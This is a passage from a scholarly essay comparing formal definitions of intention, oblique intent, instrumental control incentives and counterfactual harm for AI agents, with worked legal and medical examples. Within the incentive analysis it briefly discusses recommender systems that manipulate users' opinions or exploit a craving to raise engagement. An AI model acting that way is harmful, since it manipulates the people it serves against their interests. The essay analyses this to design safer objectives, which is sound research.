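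Theorem 7 generalises this. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in setting e, then guaranteeing the outcome in e changes nothing, so we can drop e from the set. In every setting of a minimal set, therefore, the alternative would have led to a different outcome.

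Corollary 8 states that if an outcome would be the same under every policy in some setting, then the agent does not intentionally cause it there with any policy. This is true of the sleeping user but not in general. Ward and colleagues argue for both results with the simple but-for test, which holds nothing else fixed. Using that test is a mistake when the agent intends several outcomes that affect one another.

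Carol provides a counterexample. Suppose Bob knows that she will burn down his garage if he does not, and suppose that he would hate this, because she would go to prison. Her lighting the fire subtracts 50 from his utility. If he lights it himself, he gets 79 as before. These are his utilities if he stays indoors:

| Guaranteed | What happens | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Carol burns the garage | 100 − 20 − 50 = 30 |
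| The garage burns | Carol burns the garage | 30 |
| Carol lights nothing | The garage stands | 0 |
| Both | The garage burns without Carol | 100 − 20 = 80 |

Only the pair makes staying indoors at least as good as lighting the fire, so by Definition 6 Bob intentionally causes the garage to burn, although it burns under either policy. This verdict is sensible, since he wanted the garage to burn without Carol doing it. It contradicts Corollary 8 but not Theorem 7, because Bob's fire is still an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Holding the other intended outcomes at their actual values repairs the theorem's proof in general. The corollary needs an extra condition, for instance that the outcome is the only one in its minimal set.

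The definition also implies that an agent can intentionally cause only what actually happens. This seems to conflict with one of Ashton's requirements for a legal definition, that intent should not depend on success. Ward and colleagues reply that their definition depends on the agent's model, not on how things turned out. Applying this reply means looking at settings that did not occur. If a bomber's fuse turns out to be wet, he has not intentionally caused a death, but his minimal set contains the settings in which the fuse was dry, and a court could describe his attempt by pointing to those.

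### Two charges against the 2018 definition

Ward and colleagues object that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about a particular value, an agent can intend an outcome it has no influence over and can fail to intend the outcome that was its reason for acting. They illustrate both problems with the sleeping user. They argue that the best possible outcome for the program is that he falls asleep, so by the 2018 definition it intends him to watch only when he is asleep.

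This doesn't follow from the example as they first describe it. The variable for watching has two values, and a sleeping viewer is worth the same as one who is awake. The 2018 definition then implies that the program intends the user to watch, which is correct, but it implies nothing about sleep.

To support these objections, we need a variable with three values: the user doesn't watch (worth 0), watches awake (worth 1), or sleeps while the app plays all night (worth 2). Suppose he falls asleep with probability 0.2 and otherwise likes comedy or drama with probability 0.4 each. Showing addictive videos is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and "always comedy" is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the variable were guaranteed to turn out as it does under the addictive policy, "always comedy" would also be worth 1.2, so the program intends to affect this variable. Its best possible value is sleep. By the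 2018 definition, the program therefore intends the user to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend him to watch awake, even though that outcome is why it chose addictive videos. Under Definition 6, guaranteeing the outcome in the drama setting is enough to raise "always comedy" to 1.2, so the only outcome the program intentionally causes is that drama lovers watch awake.

So both charges succeed against the definition as written, but the first depends on the modeller putting sleeping and watching into one variable. If sleep has its own variable, the program can't intend it even under the 2018 definition, because fixing a variable that no action affects never improves an alternative action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that verdicts depend on the choice of variables, and they could reply that combining these two was a bad choice.

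That reply does little to answer the second objection. In the lottery example, the 2018 definition implies that the buyer intends only the jackpot, and it would be strange to need a separate variable for each prize.

Definition 6 does better here, though its answer depends on the ticket's price. Suppose the jackpot contributes 1 to the ticket's expected value and a smaller prize contributes 0.5. At a price of 0.2, buying the ticket is worth 1.3. If the buyer were guaranteed the jackpot without a ticket in the settings where he would have won it, not buying would be worth 1. He would still buy the ticket for the smaller prize, so he intends both. At a price of 0.6, buying is worth only 0.9, so he would not buy the ticket if he had the same guarantee, and he intends only the jackpot.

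This is defensible for lottery tickets but less so for the surgeon, whose operation had a 30 per cent chance of a cure and was worth 29 to her. Suppose the operation works on two forms of the disease, one with probability 0.295 and the other with probability 0.005. Guaranteeing a cure for the common form alone makes not operating worth 0.295 × 100 = 29.5, which is more than 29, so the rare form is never in a minimal set. If the patient turns out to have the rare form and she cures him, she did not do so intentionally under Definition 6. If the model treated the two forms as one, the same cure would be intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test avoids this problem because it fixes a variable in all settings at once.

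The two accounts are still closely related. Ward and colleagues also restate the 2018 definition relative to a single alternative, and they prove that whenever an agent intends to affect a variable under that restated definition, it intentionally causes at least one outcome of that variable under their own.

### Instrumental control incentives

Tom Everitt, one of the five authors, had earlier worked on a related idea that does not refer to any particular agent's reasons. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) ask which variables a decision problem gives an agent a motive to control. An earlier concept, the value of control, applies to any variable the agent would benefit from being able to set however it liked. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that this includes things the agent can't bring about. A chess program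 would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but it has no move that produces one.

An instrumental control incentive takes account of what the agent can do. Let U(X as under d) be the agent's utility if it keeps to its actual decision but the variable X takes the value it would have had under another decision, d. The effect of d then reaches utility only through X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes, if for every optimal policy there is some d such that

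E[U(X as under d)] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations are conditional on the observations. Everitt and colleagues explain it as a question: if the agent could choose its influence on X separately from its other effects, would the choice matter?

They also prove that the graph alone determines where such incentives are possible. A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility variable. Ward and colleagues prove the same for intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through it (Theorem 10), and every graph with such a path has some equations and probabilities under which an agent intends the outcome (Theorem 11).

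This criterion is useful because it can be applied without numbers. In the original garage story, the car has no outgoing arrow, so Bob can't intend its loss whatever the equations are. Searching for minimal sets is computationally demanding, so ruling out variables this way first saves a lot of work.

The criterion can also guide design. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender's posts change a user's opinions, which affect how often he clicks. Because of this path, the recommender can have an incentive to manipulate him. They propose removing the path by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of his original opinions. Path-specific objectives develop the same idea. But Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions might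 have an incentive to change something correlated with them, and then behave in much the same way.

### Where incentive and intention come apart

Ward and colleagues regard the shared criterion as a key result, which they take to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. That claim is too strong, because the criterion only identifies what is possible given the graph. Once numerical values are assigned, either an incentive or an intention can exist without the other.

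Suppose Bob regrets the loss of Alice's car, which subtracts 5 from his utility. Lighting the fire is now worth 100 − 20 − 1 − 5 = 74, which is still his best option. If he lit the fire but the car fared as it would have without the fire, he would get 79. Because these utilities differ, he has an instrumental control incentive on the car. But he doesn't intend to destroy it. If the car were certain to burn anyway, staying indoors would be worth −5 instead of 0, and he would have no less reason to light the fire. Adding the car to any other set of guaranteed outcomes only makes staying indoors worse, so no minimal set includes the car.

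The incentive exists because the definition requires only that utility would be *different*, not that it would be lower. Bob's incentive is to save the car. If he could move it out of the way first at a loss of 1, he would do that and get 78. He would then intend the car to survive, relative to the alternative of lighting the fire without moving the car.

A program can also intend an outcome without having an instrumental control incentive on it. We can show this by adding a variable to the first recommender example. Suppose addictive videos work by making the user crave more, and he watches if the video matches his taste or if he has the craving. We compare a program that always shows addictive videos with the policy "always comedy". If drama lovers were certain to have the craving, "always comedy" would be worth 1 instead of 0.5, so the program intentionally causes the craving. Yet there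 is no instrumental control incentive on the craving, because an incentive has to exist under *every* optimal policy, and under one of them, matching the user's taste, he watches with or without the craving.

The task therefore has no control incentive on the craving, although training might well produce a program that uses the craving as a means. The definition of an incentive is supposed to describe what the task requires of any optimal agent, so this result is not an error in the definition. Intention describes the reasons for one policy, which may not be optimal. Everitt and colleagues called Kleiman-Weiner's 2015 definition of intention more refined than their own concept, since it includes only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. They also thought that it was not properly formalised, and Definition 6 supplies much of what they found missing.

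### Several decisions, several agents, and a rival approach

Ward and colleagues leave models with more than one decision variable to future work. Treating a whole policy as one decision makes it awkward to ask what an agent intended by one particular step.

Hammond and colleagues had already adapted the 2018 definition to games with several agents and several decisions. They change one decision and leave all the other decision rules unchanged, including the agent's own later ones. In their example, one robot moves quickly through a warehouse and risks breaking something, and a second robot responds by patrolling, which obstructs the first. They conclude that the second robot does not intend the obstruction, because the only minimal set contains just its own utility. The graph supports the same conclusion, since no path leads from the first robot's utility to the second's.

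A test that keeps later decisions fixed may underestimate how good the alternative is, because an agent that learned that some outcome was certain would often change the rest of its plan. Hammond and colleagues also treat the model as common knowledge among the agents. They suggest that this assumption suits a third party who has to assess blame, but it leaves out agents that misunderstand each other.

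More recent work provides parts of a fuller account. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, show how to turn a causal model into a game that unfolds in steps, where each step corresponds to an intervention on the agents' variables. They study the effects of strategies, not the reasons for them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) starts from sequences of decisions and bases a definition of intention on an analogy between optimal planning agents and the older belief-desire-intention agents. It treats agreement on a formal definition as an open problem.

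Compagno and Zennaro object to adding decision and utility variables to a causal model at all. They argue that if an agent's intention is a variable in the model that responds to an effect and acts on its cause, the graph contains a cycle. They also argue that such a model no longer distinguishes a system left to itself from one in which an agent has intervened.

The first objection does not apply to the account of Ward and colleagues, because their graphs have no cycles by definition. Intention isn't a variable in their models. Bob lights the fire because of the payout, but this connection comes from how he compares policies, and the graph has no arrow from the payout back to his decision.

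The second objection is stronger. A structural causal influence model exists before anyone chooses a policy, but its decision variable has no value until then, so the model does not specify what would happen if nobody acted. Compagno and Zennaro build that baseline into their definition. Hammond and colleagues suggest adding it to structural causal influence models by giving each decision a default value such as "do nothing". Such a default would also be a natural first member of the reference set in Definition 6.

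## The view that almost certain side effects should count as intended

On both of the accounts above, Bob does not intend the loss of Alice's car, even if he is sure it will burn. Hal Ashton thinks that a definition for legal use must also count almost certain side effects as intended. His main example, the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance, comes from the Law Commission, which proposes law reforms in England and Wales. The man knows that the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, though killing them is not his purpose.

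In Ashton's model, the payout is worth 100 to the bomber, and the deaths have some negative value, say −10. Planting a bomb that is sure to explode is worth 100 − 10 = 90. If he doesn't plant the bomb, he goes shopping, which is worth 1.

| Guaranteed | Bomber's utility if he goes shopping | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| Insurance paid | 1 + 100 = 101 | Yes |
| Plane explodes | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | Yes |
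| Passengers die | 1 − 10 = −9 | No |

He intends the payout and the explosion but not the deaths. (Under Ashton's restatement of the minimality condition, he would intend the deaths too, just as Bob would intend to affect Alice's car.) Ashton reaches the same verdict with a modified version of the 2015 definition, in which each outcome is made impossible instead of guaranteed. The man would go shopping if the insurer could not pay, but he would still plant the bomb if the passengers could not die.

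English law can nevertheless treat this man as a murderer, because oblique intent can be enough for murder.

### Why aims and means may not be enough

If only aims and means counted as intended, anyone accused of a serious crime could name some other aim and describe the harm as a side effect. Ashton expects this problem to be especially common with algorithms, which he argues are less likely to aim at a harm than to cause one while pursuing something else. A program may pursue one objective with so little common sense that it adopts a policy any person would find unforgivable.

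In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, Ashton (2022) argues that the term "side effect" makes the problem worse. AI safety researchers have used it for any bad effect that is not explicit in the agent's reward function, typically a broken vase. By that standard, the explosion of the plane could be a side effect, although the bomber needs it to get paid. Ashton also thinks that calling a harm a side effect tacitly reduces responsibility for it. He would first identify the intended outcomes, then the intermediate outcomes necessary for them, and count only the policy's other effects as side effects.

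He then grades responsibility using the four levels of the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes. A person may cause a harm purposely (it was their aim), knowingly (they knew it was almost certain), recklessly (they foresaw the risk and went ahead) or negligently (a reasonable person would have foreseen it). Causing harm knowingly corresponds roughly to oblique intent.

### Seven requirements for a definition

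Ashton lists seven criteria for a legally usable definition of intent. Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets all but the sixth and that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does worse, but they do not check the older definition against each criterion. Doing so gives a more mixed result for both definitions.

| Requirement | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent can intend a result of its action only if it foresees it | Partly: it must think the result possible, but may have no influence over it | Yes |
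| 2. A directly intended result need not be likely | Yes, if it is the best possible result | Mostly, but a likelier result can push it out of the minimal set |
| 3. Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Intent does not depend on success | Yes | Yes, if we also look at settings that did not occur |
| 5. An agent that intends an end intends the necessary means | Not always | Not always |
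| 6. Side effects can be obliquely intended | No | No |
| 7. Intending a result of future actions requires a commitment to those actions | Only if the "action" is a whole policy | Yes, because the agent chooses a policy |

The fifth row may be surprising, since both definitions are supposed to cover means. But the explosion passed the test by only 1, which is what shopping is worth to the bomber. If he mildly dislikes shopping, so that it is worth −1, then shopping with the explosion guaranteed is worth −1 + 100 − 10 = 89. This is less than 90, so he would still plant the bomb, and the explosion fails the test. The payout still passes, because shopping with the payout guaranteed is worth 99, and no minimal set contains the explosion. Both definitions therefore imply that he intends to be paid for the destruction of his plane but does not intend the destruction itself.

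Ashton avoids this by adding a separate rule that an agent intends any result it causes that is necessary for something it directly intends. A definition of oblique intent would also count the explosion as intended, because the bomber knows that he can't be paid without it. So someone who cares only about means has a reason to want such a definition.

### The definition of oblique intent

In *R v Woollin* (1998), the relevant English authority, the House of Lords replaced a murder conviction with one for manslaughter. The trial judge had used the phrase "substantial risk" in directing the jury, which blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Under the approved direction, jurors may find the necessary intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this. The word "may" leaves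 open whether jurors must find intention when both conditions are met. Lord Steyn took the stronger view that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result" (quoted in Legum's brief on the case).

Ashton turns this into a formal definition. Suppose an agent directly intends Z = z by doing a, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense of intending to bring about an outcome. It *obliquely intends* X = x, where X is a different variable, with threshold C (a number between 0 and 1) if either

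- (a) Pr(X = x, given a) > C, or
- (b) Pr(X = x, given a and Z = z) > C.

To check clause (a), we add up the probabilities of all the settings in which a would lead to x. For clause (b), we look only at the settings in which the agent would get what it wants, and ask in what proportion of them x happens too:

Pr(X = x and Z = z, given a) / Pr(Z = z, given a)

The probabilities are the agent's own.

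Clause (a) resembles the *Woollin* direction. To see why Ashton needs clause (b), suppose the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of detonating. If it does, everyone on board dies and the insurer pays. Planting it has a 0.015 probability of killing the passengers, far below any threshold for virtual certainty, so clause (a) is not met. But the bomber gets his money only if the plane explodes, and then the passengers are certain to die. Clause (b) gives 0.015 / 0.015 = 1, which is greater than C whatever C is, so he obliquely intends the deaths.

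This matches the law on direct intent, under which the likelihood of the result doesn't matter either. It would be odd if the bomber could avoid a murder charge by using unreliable explosives. A Home Office draft bill similarly says that a person intends a result if he knows that it would ordinarily follow from achieving his purpose. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge, however, would not cover the unreliable bomb, because it requires practical certainty that the conduct will cause the result.

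Under clause (b), the payout is evidence that the plane exploded. If we instead intervened to produce the payout, as in the test for direct intent, the plane could stay intact and the passengers live.

Ashton also considers a case where the bomb is a dud. The bomber still obliquely intended the deaths, because his state of mind when he planted it was the same. This would be true even if the police had sold him a fake that could never explode, provided he believed it had some chance of working.

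### What the definition needs to know

Neither clause mentions utility, so it makes no difference whether the bomber values the deaths at −10, −80 or 0, or what a payout without an explosion would be worth to him. An investigator could read the two probabilities from a program that predicts the results of its actions, even if nobody knew what utility the program assigned to the harm. Ashton reasonably counts this as an advantage.

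However, the definition requires the agent to directly intend something, and the test for direct intention still depends on the agent's utilities. With the unreliable bomb and deaths valued at −10, planting it is worth 0.015 × 90 = 1.35. This is more than shopping is worth, so the bomber directly intends the payout and obliquely intends the deaths. If he values the deaths at −40 instead, planting the bomb is worth only 0.015 × 60 = 0.9, and he should go shopping. If he miscalculates and plants it anyway, the utility-based test implies that he directly intends nothing, for the same reason that Bob intended nothing when he failed to check the weather. He then has no oblique intentions either. But a man who kills people for money should not be cleared of intending their deaths because he gave those deaths more weight.

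The best remedy is probably to establish the direct intention in some other way, such as from the objective the program was given or from how it behaves when it cannot achieve that objective. As Ashton points out, clause (a) only requires us to know that the agent intended *something*. For clause (b), we also need to know what the agent intended, because we have to calculate how likely the harm is if it succeeds.

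We also need to know the aim so that we don't accuse agents of intending what they were trying to prevent. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who will die without the operation and has a 1 per cent chance of surviving with it, so his death is almost certain even if she operates. Ashton's definition exempts her because she intends him to live, and survival and death are values of the same variable. But the exemption depends on how we describe her aim. If the model has separate variables for whether she removes the tumour and whether the patient dies, and she directly intends only the removal, then clause (a) implies that she obliquely intends his death.

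### Effects that nobody would call intended

By planting the bomb, the man makes it certain that he will not go shopping, so he obliquely intends not to go. Ashton admits that this is slightly strange but doesn't think it matters much. He is right about courts, which apply the definition only to results that the law forbids. But the example shows that the definition covers what an agent knowingly brings about, which is much more than we would ordinarily say it intended.

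A more serious defect is that the formal definition doesn't require the agent to cause the side effect. In the version of the garage story with weather, Bob gets his payout only when it is dry. Dry weather is certain given that he succeeds, so he obliquely intends it by clause (b). By clause (a), he also obliquely intends anything that was almost certain whatever he did, such as tomorrow's sunrise, if the model has a variable for it. The problem doesn't show up in the plane example because every variable except the background ones depends on the bomber's choice. Ashton's informal version requires the action or the intended result to cause the side effect. Adding that requirement to the formal version excludes the weather and the sunrise, but not the shopping.

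Whether a side effect counts as intended can also depend on how much behaviour we treat as one decision. Suppose a program makes a thousand decisions, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone. No single decision comes close to meeting clause (a), but the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. If we treat the whole policy as a single decision, as Ward and colleagues do, the program obliquely intends that somebody gets hurt. By the same reasoning, so does a well-run bus company, because it knows that some of its passengers will have accidents over the decades.

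### Blame and permission

Ashton suggests that a court could use the definition to judge a program's actions, and that a program could use it to restrict its own plans. The second use conflicts with the doctrine of double effect. The tactical bomber is as sure as the terror bomber that civilians will die. If he may not obliquely intend deaths, he may not attack the military target, which removes the doctrine's distinction between the two men.

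The trolley problem is worse. An agent that pulls the lever to save five people obliquely intends the death of the man on the side track. An agent that leaves the lever alone in order to spare him obliquely intends the deaths of the five, which are just as certain. A program that had to reject every plan with an obliquely intended death would have no plan left. (Criminal law largely avoids this because it usually punishes failures to act only when the person had a duty of care.)

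Ashton takes another example from the legal scholar J. C. Smith. A father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but that the child would otherwise die. The exemption for results that the agent is trying to prevent does not apply, because the father is trying to prevent death, not injury. By Ashton's definition, he obliquely intends the injury. Few people would want a rescue robot to leave the child inside for that reason.

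The natural reply is that oblique intent is a test of who has to answer for a harm, not of whether the harm was permissible. Ashton takes this view of surgery. He holds that a surgeon is not culpable for the damage she does in a life-saving operation, whether we say she intends it directly or obliquely. The doctrine of double effect excuses her, and he places that doctrine, like the legal defence of necessity, outside the theory of intent. Gervais and Nay (2026) support a similar distinction in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that legal intent was never simply a report of someone's mental state and that the law uses it to allocate blame and manage risk. A court can then count the passengers' deaths as intended for a murder charge without contradicting a philosopher who says that the bomber did not aim at them.

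This works for courts, which can find that a defendant intended a harm and then consider whether he had an excuse. A program that discards a plan as soon as it finds an obliquely intended harm would reject the rescue and the surgery, so it would have to check for excuses first. If the excuse is double effect, the program must also determine whether the harm was an aim, a means or a side effect, and for that it needs a definition of direct intent. The Model Penal Code's separate terms, purpose and knowledge, would suit such a program better than one term for both.

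## The view that constraints should measure harm and ignore intention

If a program's only constraint were a limit on the harm it causes, it would not have to sort its effects into aims, means and side effects. Alice has lost her car whatever Bob's reasons were. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this idea into a formula, and then into an objective that a program can maximise.

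### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under both treatments 80 per cent survive, but they say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

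To capture this difference, they compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If action a in circumstances x led to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ Pr(Y = y* under ā, given a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum is over the outcomes y* that the default action might have had. U is the utility of the person affected, not of the agent. The probability comes from the same three steps that told us whether Alice's car would have survived if Bob had left his matches at home. Because of the "max", only cases in which the person would have been better off count as harm. Cases in which they would have been worse off count as benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

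Their model of the disease has three independent background variables. Half of the patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. Survival is worth 1 and death 0.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of death | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harm: dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
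| Benefit: lives, but would have died untreated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for harm:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. Treatment 1 is now worth 0.8 and Treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ prefers Treatment 1.

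Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Suppose an AI assistant manages an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the original $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, whatever weight it puts on variance, because the penalty includes variance that the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, makes the trade if λ, the weight it puts on harm, is above about 12. If λ is lower, it multiplies the investment by 20.

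### The drug-dosing experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The model, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials, predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. With no drug as the default, the best dose was 19.3 mg when λ was 0 and 17.3 mg when λ was 100. They found that lowering the dose enough to lose 2 per cent of the average improvement would remove 90 per cent of the expected harm.

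This result comes from a calculation on a fitted model, not a trial of the lower doses. "Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so it excludes physical side effects. The expected harm was also very small to begin with. With the published parameters, it is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. The experiment shows that giving up a little effectiveness can greatly reduce this kind of harm, but it doesn't show that the usual dose caused much of it.

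### Why outcome data are not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that methods without counterfactuals can't get the same results in general. Training a program on feedback that penalises deaths under Treatment 2 more heavily, for example, would not be enough. Suppose the allergy occurs only in patients who are not robust. Treatment 2 then kills only people who would have died anyway, and its expected harm is 0. If the allergy occurs only in robust patients, the expected harm is 0.2. The survival rate is 80 per cent in both cases, so an objective that depends only on the treatment, the circumstances and the outcome gives both cases the same score.

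Their Theorem 4 generalises this. For any such objective, there is some change in the environment after which maximising it leads to needless harm: another available action would have been at least as good for the person and less harmful. This is true even if the program retrains after the change. (The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends to some extent on outcomes and not just on which action the agent takes.)

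The result also makes harm difficult to measure. A trial shows how many patients die on each treatment, but not which of them would have lived without it. Given only the survival rates, the expected harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Deciding which treatment is harmful requires a causal model, which outcome data cannot fully confirm. Richens and colleagues accept that the data alone don't determine the harm, though one can calculate an upper bound.

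### A rival definition of harm

Joseph Halpern, who had already helped to define intention, also worked on a different definition of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* in place of a default action. This is a level of well-being, chosen to suit the context, below which a person can count as harmed. An action harms someone if

- the outcome is worse for them than the default utility, and
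- the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has Halpern's sense, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values. *Strict* harm also requires that the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

In one disputed case, a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues say the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the formula of Richens and colleagues compares the action with itself and gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good conduct. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient probably wants a comparison with no drug, which does show harm.

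In a clearer test, Carol will burn down the garage if Bob doesn't, so Alice's car burns either way. With staying indoors as the default, the basic formula implies that Bob didn't harm Alice. The rival definition implies that he did, since the car would have survived if he had stayed indoors and Carol had still not started a fire. Richens and colleagues can also conclude that Bob harmed Alice by using a more general formula that ignores effects along chosen causal paths, here the path through Carol. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths can choose them to get a particular verdict.

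But a definition based on actual causation can also count an act as harmful when it isn't. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second sniper shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier was going to die whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him.

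The definitions also give different numbers for the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm by how far the outcome's utility falls below the default utility or that of the better alternative, whichever is lower. They conclude that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent are those who die on Treatment 1 but would have survived on Treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). Richens and colleagues would say that these patients missed a benefit, since they would also have died untreated. The 20 per cent appears to be everyone Treatment 2 kills, including a few whom nothing could have saved.

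Limiting harm to a whole population also requires a way to combine harms to different people. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected total harm as one that gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same injury. Beckers and colleagues point out that people feel quite differently about these two policies, and they argue that adding up expected harms is not always appropriate.

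### Blame without intention

The same paper by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that defines intention also defines a *degree of blameworthiness* that makes no reference to it. Take an outcome φ, the agent's action a and an alternative a′, and let

δ = max{0, Pr(φ, given a) − Pr(φ, given a′)}

This is how much more likely a made the outcome. The agent's blameworthiness relative to a′ is then

δ · (N − max{c(a′) − c(a), 0}) / N

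where c is the cost of an action, such as effort or danger, and N is a number greater than any of these costs. A larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose someone could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life, so that δ is 1. If that sacrifice has a cost of 90, doing nothing has a cost of 0, and N is 100, his blameworthiness for the stranger's death is 0.1. In the trolley problem the costs are equal, and pulling the lever raises the probability of the one man's death from 0 to 1, so the agent is fully blameworthy for that death even though he intended only to save the five. By the same formula, an agent who leaves the lever alone is fully blameworthy for the other five deaths, so knowing that an outcome would be blameworthy does not tell the agent what to do.

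Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't recommend ignoring intention, which they regard as one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and blameworthiness. Under their companion definition of praiseworthiness, an agent gets no praise for a good outcome it did not intend.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow blameworthiness to depend on probabilities other than the agent's own. A doctor may believe that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read its warning. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it.

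### Objective standards in law

Lawyers call this an objective standard because it depends on what a person should have known or done, not on what was in their mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should use such standards for AI. They say current programs do not have intentions as humans do, so if liability required intention, an owner might avoid it by using a program. They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and deployed it took reasonable care. In both cases, people and companies are liable.

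Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model invents a list of someone's crimes, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model had that state of mind. They would treat the model like a defective product and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable steps to prevent such output.

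Besides claiming that programs lack intentions, they argue that the law's best reason for considering a person's state of mind before imposing liability is to protect liberty. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes may keep quiet when they have something valuable to say. Programs have no liberty to protect, and fear does not silence them. This would be true even of a program that met Ward and colleagues' definition of intention.

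The presumption about foreseeable consequences would treat every foreseeable accident as intended, whereas Ashton's oblique intent requires near certainty. This may be acceptable as a way to decide who pays, but it removes any distinction between what a program was trying to do and what it only risked. Gervais and Nay would keep some of that distinction. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and they draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed strategies.

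### Two agents that do the same harm

A harm measure cannot distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track leads back to the main one, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. If we measure harm person by person, with doing nothing as the default, pulling the lever harms one man in both the loop version and the standard one. In both, an agent with the objective V gets −1 − λ for pulling the lever and −5 for doing nothing, so it pulls the lever whenever λ is below 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically find pulling the lever less permissible in the loop version.

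The distinction has practical consequences even if one rejects that intuition. Suppose Bob's fire has a 0.9 probability of spreading to Alice's car, and losing the car is worth −10 to Alice and −5 to Bob, who would regret it. In one version, the insurer pays if the garage burns. In the other, it pays only if the car burns too. If Bob simply lights the fire, the expected harm to Alice is 9 in both versions. Now suppose Bob can also push the car closer to the garage, so that it is certain to burn, or move it to safety. Either option takes effort worth 1.

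| Bob's action | Harm to Alice | Bob's utility if the insurer pays for the garage alone | Bob's utility if the insurer pays only when the car burns too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights the fire | 9 | 74.5 | 64.5 |
| Pushes the car closer first | 10 | 73 | 73 |
| Moves the car to safety first | 0 | 78 | −22 |

The Bob who doesn't need the car to burn moves it out of the way, while the Bob who does makes sure it burns. Someone who had only seen them light fires and measured the harm would have had no reason to expect this difference.

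A defender of the harm measure can fairly reply that pushing the car closer is itself an action, with a higher expected harm. If we subtract λ times that harm from Bob's utility, any λ above 7.3 keeps the second Bob indoors, while the first still moves the car to safety. Nobody has to know what either of them intends. On this view, bad intentions matter only when they lead to harmful actions, and a penalty on harm already covers those.

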